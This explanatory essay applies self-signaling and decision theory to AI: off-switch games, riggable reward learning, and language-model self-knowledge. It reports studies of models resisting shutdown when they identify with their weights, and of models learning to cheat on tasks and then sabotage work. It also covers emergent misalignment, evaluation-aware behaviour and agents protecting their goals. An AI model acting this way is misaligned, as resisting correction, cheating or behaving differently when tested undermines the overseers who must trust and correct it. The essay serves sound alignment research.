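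Evidence that people give up after a lapse is less precise than these models. Bénabou and Tirole cite the psychologist Roy Baumeister and his colleagues, who describe "lapse-activated snowballing," in which a small transgression leads to a much larger loss of control. They argue that "Just Say No" campaigns against drugs can backfire for this reason. But Bénabou and Tirole give no figures for how often a lapse leads to collapse. Even when a binge follows a first drink, self-image may not be the cause, because alcohol itself weakens restraint and whatever made the first drink tempting may still be present.

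A recent experiment on honesty is evidence against the idea that a damaged self-image removes the reason to behave well. In *The positive effect of moral self-concept on fraudulent behavior*, Keller and Szakal (2025) asked Hungarian university students to recall times when they had behaved immorally. The students then rolled a die under a cup, where nobody else could see it, and reported the number for money. Recalling their misdeeds lowered the students' opinion of their own morality, and they cheated less.

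Keller and Szakal interpret the result as moral cleansing. That makes sense if the students thought they could still improve or had something to prove, but not if they had concluded that they were bad people. Recalling misdeeds may also have reminded them of moral rules, which could reduce cheating without any change in self-image. An old misdeed also differs from a fresh lapse, because the students already knew about it and had presumably come to terms with it. A closer test of collapse would let people break a resolution they cared about, then compare those who blamed their character with those who had a good excuse.

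## Would an AI designed to be uncertain of its goal try to reassure itself?

People are unsure of their own dispositions because introspection fails them or because they forget. Some AI researchers want to build machines that are uncertain about their goals, since a machine that is unsure of its goal has a reason to accept correction. Whether it would also seek reassurance depends mostly on how it scores its plans. Researchers study this with formal agents, which are mathematical models of a decision-maker.

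Suppose an AI has one of two goals, A or B, and considers them equally likely. Nothing the AI does can change its goal, perhaps because the goal is whatever its user wants. Pursuing A scores 10 if the goal is A, pursuing B scores 4 if the goal is B, and pursuing the wrong goal scores nothing. If the AI has to choose immediately, it does best to pursue A, which scores 5 on average.

### Why free evidence is never unwelcome

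If the AI can learn its goal before choosing, without lowering its score, it will score 10 half the time and 4 half the time, an average of 7. Less reliable evidence helps less. With an adviser who is right 80 percent of the time, the average is 5.6. With one who is right 60 percent of the time, the average stays at 5, the same as with no advice, because A has the higher expected score even after the adviser says B.

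The statistician I. J. Good published a general proof of this in 1967. For plans a, possible goals θ and possible pieces of evidence e,

$$\max_a \sum_\theta p(\theta)\,u(a,\theta)\;\le\;\sum_e p(e)\,\max_a \sum_\theta p(\theta\mid e)\,u(a,\theta).$$

The left side is the average score of the best plan chosen now. The right side is the average score when the agent sees the evidence before choosing. An agent that has seen the evidence can ignore it and keep its original plan, which would make the two sides equal. It changes its plan only when the evidence makes another plan look better.

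*The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* (Pettigrew, 2024) traces the result to a 1931 paper by the Polish philosopher Janina Hosiasson. Frank Ramsey also had a version in his unpublished notes. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) argues that later writers neglected her paper.

The proof needs assumptions that Skyrms sets out in *The Value of Knowledge*. Collecting the evidence must require no sacrifice and must not change anything that matters. Costello breaks this condition in an Abbott and Costello film when he tests a match he has to keep dry by lighting it, which uses it up. The agent must also expect to update its beliefs correctly and then choose the best plan. A prisoner might sensibly decline to look at the evidence if she expects her captor to scramble her reasoning as soon as she sees it.

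Good's theorem doesn't cover the dictator-game players who chose not to learn what the other player would receive, because they apparently cared about their self-image as well as the payments. The AI in the example cares only about its score. Even a wish to have goal A would not by itself make it avoid evidence, because it expects outside evidence to leave its confidence in A unchanged on average. It also can't learn anything from its own choice, because it calculates that choice from probabilities it already has.

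### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies this reasoning to shutdown. A robot's goal is to do whatever is best for a human, but it is unsure what that is. It can act at once, bypassing the human's off switch; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the action and wait, leaving the human free to press the switch.

Suppose the robot thinks the action has a 70 percent chance of being worth 6 to the human and a 30 percent chance of being worth −4. Acting at once is worth 3 on average. If the robot waits for the human to decide, a human who knows what she wants will allow the action only when it is good for her, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 6 = 4.2 on average. The robot therefore leaves the switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a fully rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and that it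 is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. They compare this to the theorem about free evidence, since the robot learns from the human's decision whether the action is good.

The robot has no other use for approval. If it valued hearing that it was right, it would have a reason to propose things the human was sure to allow, even if they helped her little.

The robot's incentive to defer weakens if the human makes mistakes. In this example, if she makes the wrong choice about the switch more than about 22 percent of the time, the robot does better to act at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not let the toddler switch it off. They also warn designers against making a robot more uncertain than the evidence justifies. Such a robot would defer more readily but be less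 useful, because it would make less use of what it knew about the human's preferences.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, treat the human as the sender and the robot as the receiver. The human's type consists of her tastes and her tendency to make mistakes, and her message is a list of choices. In their example, a robot learns how much butter she likes in a risotto from her comparisons of pairs of recipes. It then decides whether to cook a new recipe, keep the old one or ask her.

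Unlike Spence's less able workers, the human in the risotto example gains nothing by lying, because the robot is trying to give her what she wants. The exception is that she might gain in a single round if she expected to press the switch by mistake, since a misleading message could correct for the error. The robot's own acts are not messages about its type, so it has nobody to reassure, including itself.

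The robot does need to keep track of its uncertainty. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) ran 1,000 simulations in which a robot learned a human's tastes from 30 imperfect choices. A robot that kept only its single best estimate of her tastes never deferred to her, while robots that kept a range of possibilities sometimes did. If communication carries a penalty, a robot that is certain of her tastes never defers, even when she is fully rational. Benavoli and colleagues add that forcing people to choose between options they can't compare makes them look erratic. That would weaken the robot's reason to defer, so they recommend letting people say that they have no preference.

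### Avoiding shutdown without seeking reassurance

An AI may bypass its off switch for reasons unrelated to its opinion of itself. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) change the game so that the AI and the human each know something the other doesn't. In their example, an assistant has code that might delete some unwanted files. Only the human knows which of two operating system versions she has, and only the assistant knows which of two kinds of code it has. All four combinations are equally likely.

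| Human's system | Value of running legacy code | Value of running modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the human does best by refusing on version 1.0 and agreeing on version 2.0, for an average of 1. The two of them do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The human can then refuse modern code on version 1.0 and agree to it on version 2.0, which raises the average to 1.75.

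The human and the assistant want the same thing, and the human is perfectly rational, yet in the best arrangement the assistant sometimes acts without permission. Asking also becomes a signal, because a human who knows the arrangement can infer from the question that the assistant has seen that the code is modern. The assistant learns nothing about its own goal by sending this signal.

Garber and colleagues show that if either party knows everything the other knows, that party can safely make every decision. Between those extremes, giving the human more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always asks when the human knows only the first digit of her version number, and the average payoff is 1. When she knows the full number, the assistant asks about only one kind of code, and the average rises to 1.33. How often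 an AI defers is therefore a poor measure of whether it is protecting a belief about its goal.

### Scoring plans by a later belief

A different AI scores each plan by the goal it will believe in once the plan is under way. Learning the truth is still worth 7 on average, but this way of scoring matters a great deal if the AI can influence what it will believe.

Suppose the AI infers its goal partly from a log of its own work. By doing work typical of goal A, which lowers its score by 1, it can ensure that it will later conclude from the log that A is its goal. It will then pursue A and, by its new belief, score 10, or 9 after subtracting the 1. That is more than the 7 it would expect from learning the truth. But the work has not changed the goal, which is just as likely to be B as before. By the original probabilities, pursuing A scores 5 on average, so the plan's expected score is only 4.

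This agent is the closest of these formal agents to a person who self-signals, because it gives something up to perform an act that will change its beliefs about itself. The table compares it with two others.

| How the AI scores its plans | Choose now | Learn the truth first | Make itself believe A |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the original probabilities, allowing for what the evidence shows about the goal | 5 | 7 | 4 |
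| By an even mixture of A and B, whatever it learns | 5 | 3.5 | 4 |
| By the goal it will later believe in | 5 | 7 | 9 |

The second AI refuses even free evidence. It foresees that it might learn its goal is B and then pursue B, which is worth only 2 by its present mixture. It overlooks that it would pursue B only if B were right.

*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) illustrates this mistake with an AI that is unsure whether it should bake cakes or kill people, an idea from a sketch by the comedian Eddie Izzard. The AI can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask its programmer which is right. Under its current weighting of the two goals, asking is worth 1 and not asking is worth 1.5, so it doesn't ask and causes three deaths. According to the blog post *Cake, or death!*, asking would be worth 2 if the AI scored each answer by the goal that the answer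 showed to be correct.

Even with this mistake corrected, the AI can still have a reason not to ask. Suppose it has worked out that the programmer would say "cake," but it changes its goal only when it actually hears the answer. If it asks, it will make one cake, worth 1. If it doesn't, it will kill three people, which it still values at 1.5 because it remains half committed to killing. It therefore avoids asking, even though it can already predict the answer. Armstrong compares this to plausible deniability. If cakes had been the easier option, the AI would have been eager to ask and willing to sacrifice something to hear the answer.

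Armstrong's remedy is a rule called "conservation of expected ethics," which requires that no action change the average of the AI's possible later beliefs about which goal is correct. A correct reasoner's beliefs about facts already have this property when they depend on outside evidence, but an AI's beliefs about its goal have it only if the designer chooses a suitable learning rule.

### Riggable and influenceable learning

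Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, turn this into a general theory. A learning process assigns probabilities to possible goals after each complete history h of actions and observations. It is unriggable if the average goal it arrives at is the same under every policy π, meaning every rule the agent might follow for choosing its actions:

$$\sum_h P(h\mid\pi)\,P(R\mid h)\quad\text{does not depend on }\pi.$$

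Here R is a possible goal, written as a reward function that scores histories. The formal definition applies the condition to the average reward function, and also at every later point in a history. The process is riggable if the agent's policy can shift this average.

A stronger condition is that the learning process be uninfluenceable, which means that facts about the environment settle the goal and the agent only discovers them. If μ is a possible environment,

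$$P(R\mid h)=\sum_\mu P(R\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h).$$

Armstrong and colleagues use the example of a child who asks her parents which career to pursue and adopts the first answer she gets. Banking will bring her a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1. If she knows her parents agree but doesn't know which career they favor, asking either one only reveals the answer, so the process is uninfluenceable. If she knows that her mother will say "banker" and her father "doctor," she can choose her goal by choosing whom to ask, so the process is riggable.

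Now suppose that asking her mother lowers both possible rewards by 1. The child still asks her, because a banker's reward of 9 is more than a doctor's reward of 1. Yet asking her mother is the worse choice whichever goal she has. Armstrong and colleagues prove that unriggable processes never lead to this kind of certain loss, but that every riggable process can, at least after some reassignment of which reward function goes with which answer.

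Unriggable learning can still go wrong if it is influenceable. For example, suppose a coin toss will decide which color an AI plays in a chess game, and its goal is for that color to win. Before the toss, it can reverse this rule so that its goal is for its opponent to win. Either way, it is equally likely to want White or Black to win, so the average goal doesn't change. But the AI will reverse the rule, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. Armstrong's earlier paper reaches a similar conclusion and requires the average to stay the same given any fact, such as how the coin lands.

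Armstrong and colleagues also trained simulated agents to move around a small grid with a parent on each side, money above and a stethoscope below. Each step carried a penalty of 0.1. The researchers counted the mother's answer as correct and compared an ordinary agent with a "counterfactual" one, whose goal was whatever it would have learned by going straight to the mother.

| What the parents would say | What the ordinary agent does | Its score by its own belief | Its score by the correct goal | Counterfactual agent's score |
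|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker," father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first case, the ordinary agent travels to hear an answer it can already predict, because only hearing it will commit the agent fully to banking. In the second, it avoids a question whose answer would be unfavorable. These look like seeking reassurance and avoiding bad news, but the agent has no feelings about being a banker. It behaves this way because its learning rule gives it a higher score for doing so.

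The counterfactual method works because nothing the agent writes or asks now can change what it would have heard otherwise. But the designer must specify that imaginary course of events in advance. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process people can modify while the AI is running will almost certainly be riggable. This is a serious difficulty, since a large part of the reason for making an AI uncertain is so that people can correct it while it runs.

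Unriggable learning also doesn't prevent every kind of manipulation. An AI that is certain its goal is to make its user smile cannot shift that belief, but it could still drug the user.

### How does this compare with taking an act at face value?

The AI can give its own log either a face-value or a true interpretation. At face value, work typical of goal A shows that the AI was working for A, which raises its average belief in A from one half to one. A true interpretation would take into account that the AI would have done the same work whichever goal it had. The log would then be no evidence of its goal, and the AI would have given up 1 unit for nothing.

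A runner who takes her runs at face value is wrong about her willpower, and an accurate test could show her that. The child who asks her mother isn't wrong about anything, because under her learning rule the answer determines what her goal is, so any mistake was the designer's. She prefers the goal of being a banker because it is easier to score well on, not because she wants to be a banker for its own sake. The best score she can get under each goal therefore plays the role that meta-utility plays for a person.

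Being unriggable is also more demanding than interpreting one's acts correctly, because an unriggable process must give the same average belief under every policy. A runner who interprets her acts correctly still thinks better of herself after a run than after a morning in bed, and her beliefs average out to what she believed beforehand only when both acts are included.

Armstrong and colleagues can require this because their agents learn only from what they observe after acting. In their formulas, the environment influences an agent's choice of action only through what the agent has already observed, so the action by itself is no new evidence. A runner's willpower does influence whether she runs, so she learns about her willpower by running. An AI could learn about its goal in the same way only if a hidden goal affected its choices other than through the probabilities it reasons with. None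 of the robots and assistants in the off-switch games has such a goal.

### Good news about copies

Good's theorem fails for an agent that follows evidential decision theory. Skyrms shows this with a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent may look inside the opaque box before choosing. The predictor is just as accurate about agents who look.

If the predictor is right 90 percent of the time, an evidential reasoner who doesn't look takes one box and expects $900,000. If she looked, she would take both boxes whatever she saw, because that would get her another $1,000. She therefore treats looking as a sign that the box is empty, and expects only $101,000 if she looks. Although looking can't remove any money from the box, she would pay up to $799,000 to avoid it.

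An AI could face a similar choice without a predictor, because developers can run many copies of the same program. Suppose 1,000 copies share a computer, and each is designed only to minimize its own running time. A copy can spend 3 minutes clearing shared storage, which saves every copy 0.01 minutes. If they all do it, each spends 3 minutes and saves 10. Under causal decision theory, each copy should still leave the storage alone, because its own work takes 3 minutes and saves it only 0.01.

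Under evidential theory, a copy's choice is also evidence about what the other 999 will choose. If deciding to clear the storage raises by d its estimate of the probability that each of the others will do so, it expects to save another 9.99d minutes. It should do the work if d is more than about 0.3. A copy has a much stronger basis for this inference than a voter has for a similar inference about like-minded voters. If the copies run identical programs on identical inputs, with no randomness, they must all choose alike and d is 1. Copies that have received different instructions or seen different data may choose differently, which would lower d.

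A copy that clears the storage expects to save time and may learn nothing about its own goal, so it is not yet reassuring itself. The case is closer to the Calvinist's if the other copies have already finished. Suppose the last copy to run can still spend 3 minutes clearing storage, though nobody, including itself, will benefit. The earlier copies have either saved it time or not. Evidential theory still recommends clearing the storage if d is more than about 0.3, because doing so would be a good sign that the earlier copies did too.

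If the last copy first checked how much time the others had saved it, that sign would lose its value and the copy would skip the work. So if the copies' choices would still tend to match after checking, an evidential reasoner would prefer not to check, just as it would prefer not to look in the box. Functional decision theory could also recommend the work when the copies run the same program, because the last copy would then be choosing what that program does everywhere it runs.

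## Do language models act to confirm what they are?

The robots in the off-switch games learn nothing from their own choices, but language models may, as people do. A language model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o or Anthropic's Claude, learns to continue text from a vast number of examples, and further training turns it into an assistant. The training leaves it with tendencies that nobody wrote down and that it may be unable to describe.

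A language model is self-signaling only if it chooses an act in order to improve its view of itself. This is easy to confuse with being able to report its own dispositions, or with changing its view of itself because of its past behavior. A model can do both without self-signaling, because it can describe itself accurately without preferring one description to another, and it can revise its description after acting without having foreseen the revision.

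### Can a model describe its own behavior?

In *Tell me about yourself*, published in 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues further trained models on a small set of examples to make risky choices. The examples never described the choices as risky, but the models afterward called themselves risk-seeking. The same year, in *Looking inward*, Felix Binder and colleagues found that a model trained to predict its own answers did so better than a different model trained on the same answers. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic inserted concepts into models' internal activity and asked the models whether they noticed anything unusual. The best models detected and named the concept about 20 percent of the time.

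These experiments concern a newly trained habit, a single answer or a passing internal state. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked whether models know how often they behave in certain ways across many situations. They compared the predictions of twelve model versions from six developers with the models' measured behavior on nine evaluations. In one evaluation, each model predicted how often it would abandon a correct answer when a user pushed back, for each of many exam subjects. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would never do so in any subject.

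The table shows the average correlation between predicted and actual behavior. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match, and 0 would mean the predictions were useless.

| What the predictor sees | Model asked about itself | Model asked about AI agents in general | Prediction from other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 (their descriptions of themselves) |
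| The model's measured record | 0.19 | – | 0.28 (one outside model reading the record) |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 (their predictions about themselves) |

The models did no worse when the question no longer referred to them, so they seem to have been drawing on a general idea of how AI assistants behave. The largest models were not significantly better at describing themselves than the smaller ones.

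This kind of ignorance makes self-signaling possible. In *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, Agolli (2026) argues that an AI agent may use information about its own reasoning to decide which conclusions to keep, while the part that assesses those conclusions has no access to that information. This resembles Mijović-Prelec and Prelec's division between an actor and an interpreter. The models also read their own records with no more insight than an outsider, much as Bem thought people do.

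Naming the model did make its answers more flattering. For harmful behavior, models predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. This difference doesn't show that the models wanted to think well of themselves, because they gave up nothing by answering flatteringly and were responding to someone else's question. Training that teaches models to disown bad conduct could produce the same bias.

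Blandfort and Pawar also tried to teach four models about themselves by training them on records of their own behavior. The models' predictions improved on the kind of question they had practiced, but the training also changed their behavior, so the predictions partly described how the models behaved before the training.

### Does writing an essay change a model's attitudes?

To test whether people's actions change their attitudes, psychologists have long had them write essays against their own views. According to Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, acting against one's beliefs causes discomfort, which people can relieve by changing those beliefs. In Bem's theory, people infer what they believe from what they wrote. Under either theory, the essay should change their attitudes more if they chose to write it, because an order would give them another explanation for having written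 it.

In the first study in *Kernels of Selfhood* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o wrote 50 favorable essays about Vladimir Putin, 50 critical ones, and 50 neutral essays about the normal distribution in statistics. After each essay, it rated Putin on four scales, with instructions to ignore the essay and rely on its broad knowledge. Its ratings still moved strongly toward the view of Putin it had just written.

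In the second study, with 900 runs, the researchers either ordered GPT-4o to write a particular kind of essay about Putin or told it that it could choose freely but that one kind would be more useful to them. Compared with writing a neutral essay, writing a favorable one raised GPT-4o's rating of Putin by 0.95 standard deviations when it was ordered to and by 1.24 when it was told it could choose. Writing a critical essay lowered the rating by 0.81 when ordered and by 1.09 when told it could choose. Differences in essay quality, as rated by Claude 3.5, did not account for the effect of choice.

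In *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) repeated the first study but sometimes had the user supply the essay. The ratings shifted toward the essay whether GPT-4o or the user had supplied it. They concluded that GPT-4o was responding to the text in its context, as language models always do, and that nothing like a self was involved. In *Reply to Cummins et al.* (2025), Lehr and colleagues denied having claimed that GPT-4o was sentient and offered new data against this objection.

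Part of the dispute is whether a model can tell its own words from a user's. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) tested 25 open-weight models, whose internal workings anyone can inspect. The researchers put the same message into a conversation as the assistant's, the user's or the system's. In 13 of the models, internal activity differed when the message was labeled as the assistant's, and no model without this difference could recognize its own messages. So some models keep track of which messages are theirs, but they identify them by the label, since the researchers could put any text in the assistant's place. GPT-4o is not an open-weight model, so the result doesn't settle what it was doing.

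Models also seem to stand by their earlier answers. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) found that they became more confident in an answer when they could see that they had already given it.

Cummins and colleagues did not repeat the study that varied choice, so their result leaves that effect unexplained. They point out that small changes in a prompt can alter a model's answers in ways people would not expect. An order and an invitation differ in tone and content as well as in the freedom they offer. Repeating the study with many wordings of each would show whether choice itself matters.

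The effect of choice in people has become doubtful too. In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) tested it on 4,898 people in 39 laboratories. People who wrote against their own views changed their attitudes more than people who wrote a neutral essay, but whether they had high or low choice made no significant difference. In *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) add that many earlier dissonance studies were too small to be reliable.

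GPT-4o therefore showed a classic effect that almost five thousand people did not. This may be because its training text contained many descriptions of the effect, and it reproduced the textbook version. The setup also seems to matter a great deal. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026) used language models to simulate participants in such experiments. The simulated people changed their attitudes when the researchers gave them explicit steps for reasoning about dissonance, self-consistency or self-perception, but never did in a minimal version without these steps.

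Even if the effect of choice holds up, it concerns what GPT-4o said after writing. Nothing in the study suggests that it wrote a favorable essay to find out whether it favored Putin, or to reassure itself that it did.

### What does a bad act teach a model?

Acts can have a more lasting effect on a model when it learns them in training. In *Emergent Misalignment*, also published in 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without being asked to and without telling the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the model then gave malicious answers about 20 percent of the time, including some that recommended that AI enslave humanity. Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to broad misconduct emergent misalignment. It did not occur when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a security class,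 although the code was the same.

Researchers have turned this finding into a technique called inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt asks for the bad behavior or says it is acceptable. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks and then began to deceive people and sabotage their work. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable reduced this wider misconduct by 75 to 90 percent, even though the model still learned to cheat.

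One interpretation is that the prompt changes what the act shows about the model's character. Suppose 5 percent of assistants are malicious. A malicious assistant slips a flaw into half of its programs, and a decent one does so in 1 percent. An unrequested flaw then raises the probability that the assistant is malicious from 5 to 72 percent. If the user asked for the flaw, both kinds of assistant would probably comply, so the probability would stay at about 5 percent.

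A simpler explanation does not involve character. Training changes a model more on examples it predicts poorly. A prompt that asks for insecure code makes such code easier to predict, so training on it changes the model less, and the model may produce the code only when a similar prompt appears. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Daniel Tan and colleagues showed that the technique also works on harmless habits. They trained a model on answers in Spanish and in capital letters, with a prompt saying the model always spoke Spanish. Without that prompt, the model later answered in English but still in capitals. Speaking Spanish is not a sign of good or bad character, so the character interpretation does not apply to this result.

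Tan and colleagues also reduced emergent misalignment by telling the model in its training prompt that it was malicious. If bad acts spread by confirming a bad self-image, this prompt should have increased misalignment. A defender of the character interpretation could reply that the model treated malice as a temporary role, but the simpler explanation accounts for the result without that assumption.

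This explanation has more trouble with the spread from flawed programs to talk of enslaving humanity, because nothing in a flawed program is about that. To get from one to the other, the model presumably relies on some idea of the kind of writer who would produce both. That idea need not be a belief about itself, and it isn't a motive. Training changes the model after it acts, and the model need not have wanted the change. A model that foresaw its training and behaved well to keep its values would not be self-signaling either, because it would be acting to influence what it became.

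Anthropic takes the character interpretation seriously in its constitution for Claude, which describes the character it hopes to give the model. For example, Anthropic worries that if it trains Claude to recommend professional help whenever a conversation turns emotional, even when this doesn't help the user, Claude might conclude that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to.

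Anthropic also acknowledges there that its training is imperfect and that parts of Claude's character will probably not turn out as intended. It hopes Claude can find its own flaws without giving up its deeper values, as people can. It wants Claude to take responsibility for mistakes without excessive anxiety or perfectionism, and to base its sense of security on its values and intentions rather than on approval or on not making mistakes.

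This is sensible advice for an agent, like Dal Bó and Terviö's official, that might otherwise stop trying after one lapse. It would also weaken the moral placebo effect, which relies on fear of losing a good self-image. But a model can take comfort in its intentions only if it knows what they are, and Blandfort and Pawar's results give some reason to doubt that it could learn them by asking itself.

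### Acting in character

A model's idea of itself can affect its choices. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, trained five open-weight models on 1,200 short exchanges about what the word "I" refers to. One version of each model learned that it was its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Other versions learned that they were a running process, a family of models, a goal or a set of preferences. The exchanges expressed no wishes and made no value judgments.

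Each version became more likely to reject a proposal to end the thing it identified with. The rejection rate rose by 45 percentage points for versions that identified with their weights, by 52 points for those that identified with a running process, and by only 8 points for those that identified with a goal. Most versions also became more willing to accept the end of things they did not identify with, so the training had not simply made them resist change.

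These models were apparently trying to achieve an outcome, the survival of what they identified with. Versions that identified with their weights agreed to be shut down 74 percent of the time when an identical copy would take over their work, but only 18 percent of the time when the replacement was unrelated. They would not have learned anything new about what they were by refusing, because their training had already settled that.

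A model may also act in character because it has learned to continue a character consistently. If it describes itself as honest and then tells an awkward truth, it may not be trying to prove its honesty.

### Who does the model think is watching?

No published experiment appears to have shown a language model giving something up to get good news about itself. A model's everyday good conduct is poor evidence of this, because models often suspect they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

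A model that considers whether it is being tested need not act differently, but it sometimes seems to. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, which looked for signs of test awareness in the model's internal activity. The audits linked these signs to a concrete choice the model made in 43 percent of the transcripts, compared with 36 percent for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. As cheema complains, Anthropic says little about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

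A model that behaves well for an evaluator is signaling to someone else, as the cold-water students may have been. In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to behave the same way whether or not it thinks anyone is testing it. But even a model that did so might only have a habit of pleasing evaluators, because training rewards behavior they approve of. Wolff's argument about reputation therefore applies at least as well to language models as to people.

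### A cleaner test

A good test would change what an act reveals while keeping its consequences the same. Suppose a model can submit its work at once or give up one point to check it again. Some copies of the model have learned that extra checking is a sign of honesty in models like them, and others that it is a sign of dishonesty. All of them know that training has already fixed how honest they are, that the checking never finds anything, and that the lost point is its only consequence. If the copies want to be honest but are unsure whether they are, self-signaling should lead the first group to check more often.

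The researchers should put these facts into earlier training rather than the test prompt, where they would sound like a hint about what to do. Hao and Ho's results suggest that plain statements learned in training can affect later choices. The training might still teach a model that checking is admirable in general, so other copies of the model should learn the same facts about an unrelated family of models. Self-signaling predicts a difference only when the facts are about the model itself.

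The audience is harder to remove, because a model can always suspect that someone will read its transcript. Researchers could instead vary where a record of the choice goes: to the evaluator, to the model's own notes for later tasks, to both or to neither. If the meaning of checking affects the choice only when the evaluator gets the record, the model is probably managing its reputation. If there is an effect when the record goes only to the model's notes, self-signaling is more likely. An effect with no record would fit Bodner and Prelec's theory, in which the agent learns about itself as it acts, but it could also mean that the language model didn't believe the transcript was private. Researchers could check its internal activity for signs of that suspicion.

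The experiment also has to distinguish self-signaling from acting in character. As in a private test of generosity for people, researchers could first give some copies a trustworthy verdict that they are honest. Suppose that honest models check 80 percent of the time and dishonest ones 20 percent. A model that starts at even odds will be 80 percent confident of its honesty if it checks and 20 percent if it doesn't. If being certain of its honesty is worth 10 points to it, checking gives it 6 more points of self-image than not checking, well above the one point it loses by checking.

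Once a verdict has made the model 99 percent confident that it is the honest kind, checking would raise that confidence to 99.8 percent and not checking would lower it to 96.1 percent. The difference is worth less than 0.4 points, so a self-signaling model should stop checking. A model that acts in character should check at least as often as before, because the verdict is evidence that it is the honest kind. Researchers can run the same model from the same starting point with and without the verdict, which is impossible with a person.

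## Would an agent that could rewrite itself keep the motive?

Unlike a person, a self-signaling agent that could edit its own program could remove its wish for good news about itself or give itself the type it hopes to have. An agent is reflectively stable if it could change its goals and decision rule but would not. Whether a self-signaler is stable depends on what it would gain from each change, judged by what it wants now.

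### Protecting goals and revising rules

In 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that most agents would protect their goals. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) gives the example of an agent that loves books and might acquire the goal of burning them. The agent will guard against this change because it would spoil its whole future by its present standards. In *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a chess robot resists attempts to make it enjoy checkers too, because it would then play less chess. It might still accept a new goal if the alternative were worse. For example, if it were running out of money, it could agree to promote a company's products in return for payment, because it couldn't play chess if it were shut down.

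According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), this argument holds only under three conditions. The agent must judge the future by its present goals, it must foresee how a rewrite would change its later choices, and its goals must not favor the rewrite. Many programs that learn by trial and error don't meet the first condition, because they learn which actions lead to reward without predicting the future. An agent that wants to be a different type doesn't meet the third.

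Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* that rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. An agent isn't neglecting a goal before it abandons it, and can't neglect it afterwards because it no longer has that goal. So the agent never fails to take the means to its ends, though it may have had poor reasons for preferring the new end. They may be right about rationality, but their argument matters less for predicting what a machine will do, because a machine that picks whichever future scores best by its current goals will usually keep those goals, whether or not dropping them would be irrational.

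An agent can also keep its goals but change the rule it uses to pursue them. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, imagine an agent that follows causal decision theory and is about to play a game against an exact copy of itself. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Once the copy exists, neither player can influence the other, so causal decision theory recommends defecting and each gets 1. But if the agent rewrites itself to cooperate before it is copied, the copy will cooperate too and each will get 2. Causal decision theory therefore recommends its own replacement, and Soares and Fallenstein call such a rule "unstable under reflection."

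They think evidential decision theory is unstable for similar reasons, and one of their examples resembles self-signaling. An AI that trades stocks believes there is a 0.4 percent chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher knows whether there is a scandal and can predict perfectly what the AI will do. The researcher asks the AI for $100 million only if either there is no scandal and the AI will pay, or there is a scandal and the AI will refuse. The researcher explains all this in the request. An AI that follows evidential decision theory pays, because paying would prove that there is no scandal.

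Paying is evidence that there is no scandal, but it doesn't prevent one. The chance of a scandal is 0.4 percent whether the AI would pay or refuse. An AI that would pay gets the request whenever there is no scandal, so it loses about $100 million on average, while an AI that would refuse loses an average of $0.6 million. Before any request arrives, even evidential decision theory therefore favors a rewrite that makes the AI refuse.

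Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) believe that an agent following functional decision theory would not want to switch to another rule. They claim this only for "fair" problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how it behaves in the problem at hand. They concede they have no precise definition of fairness.

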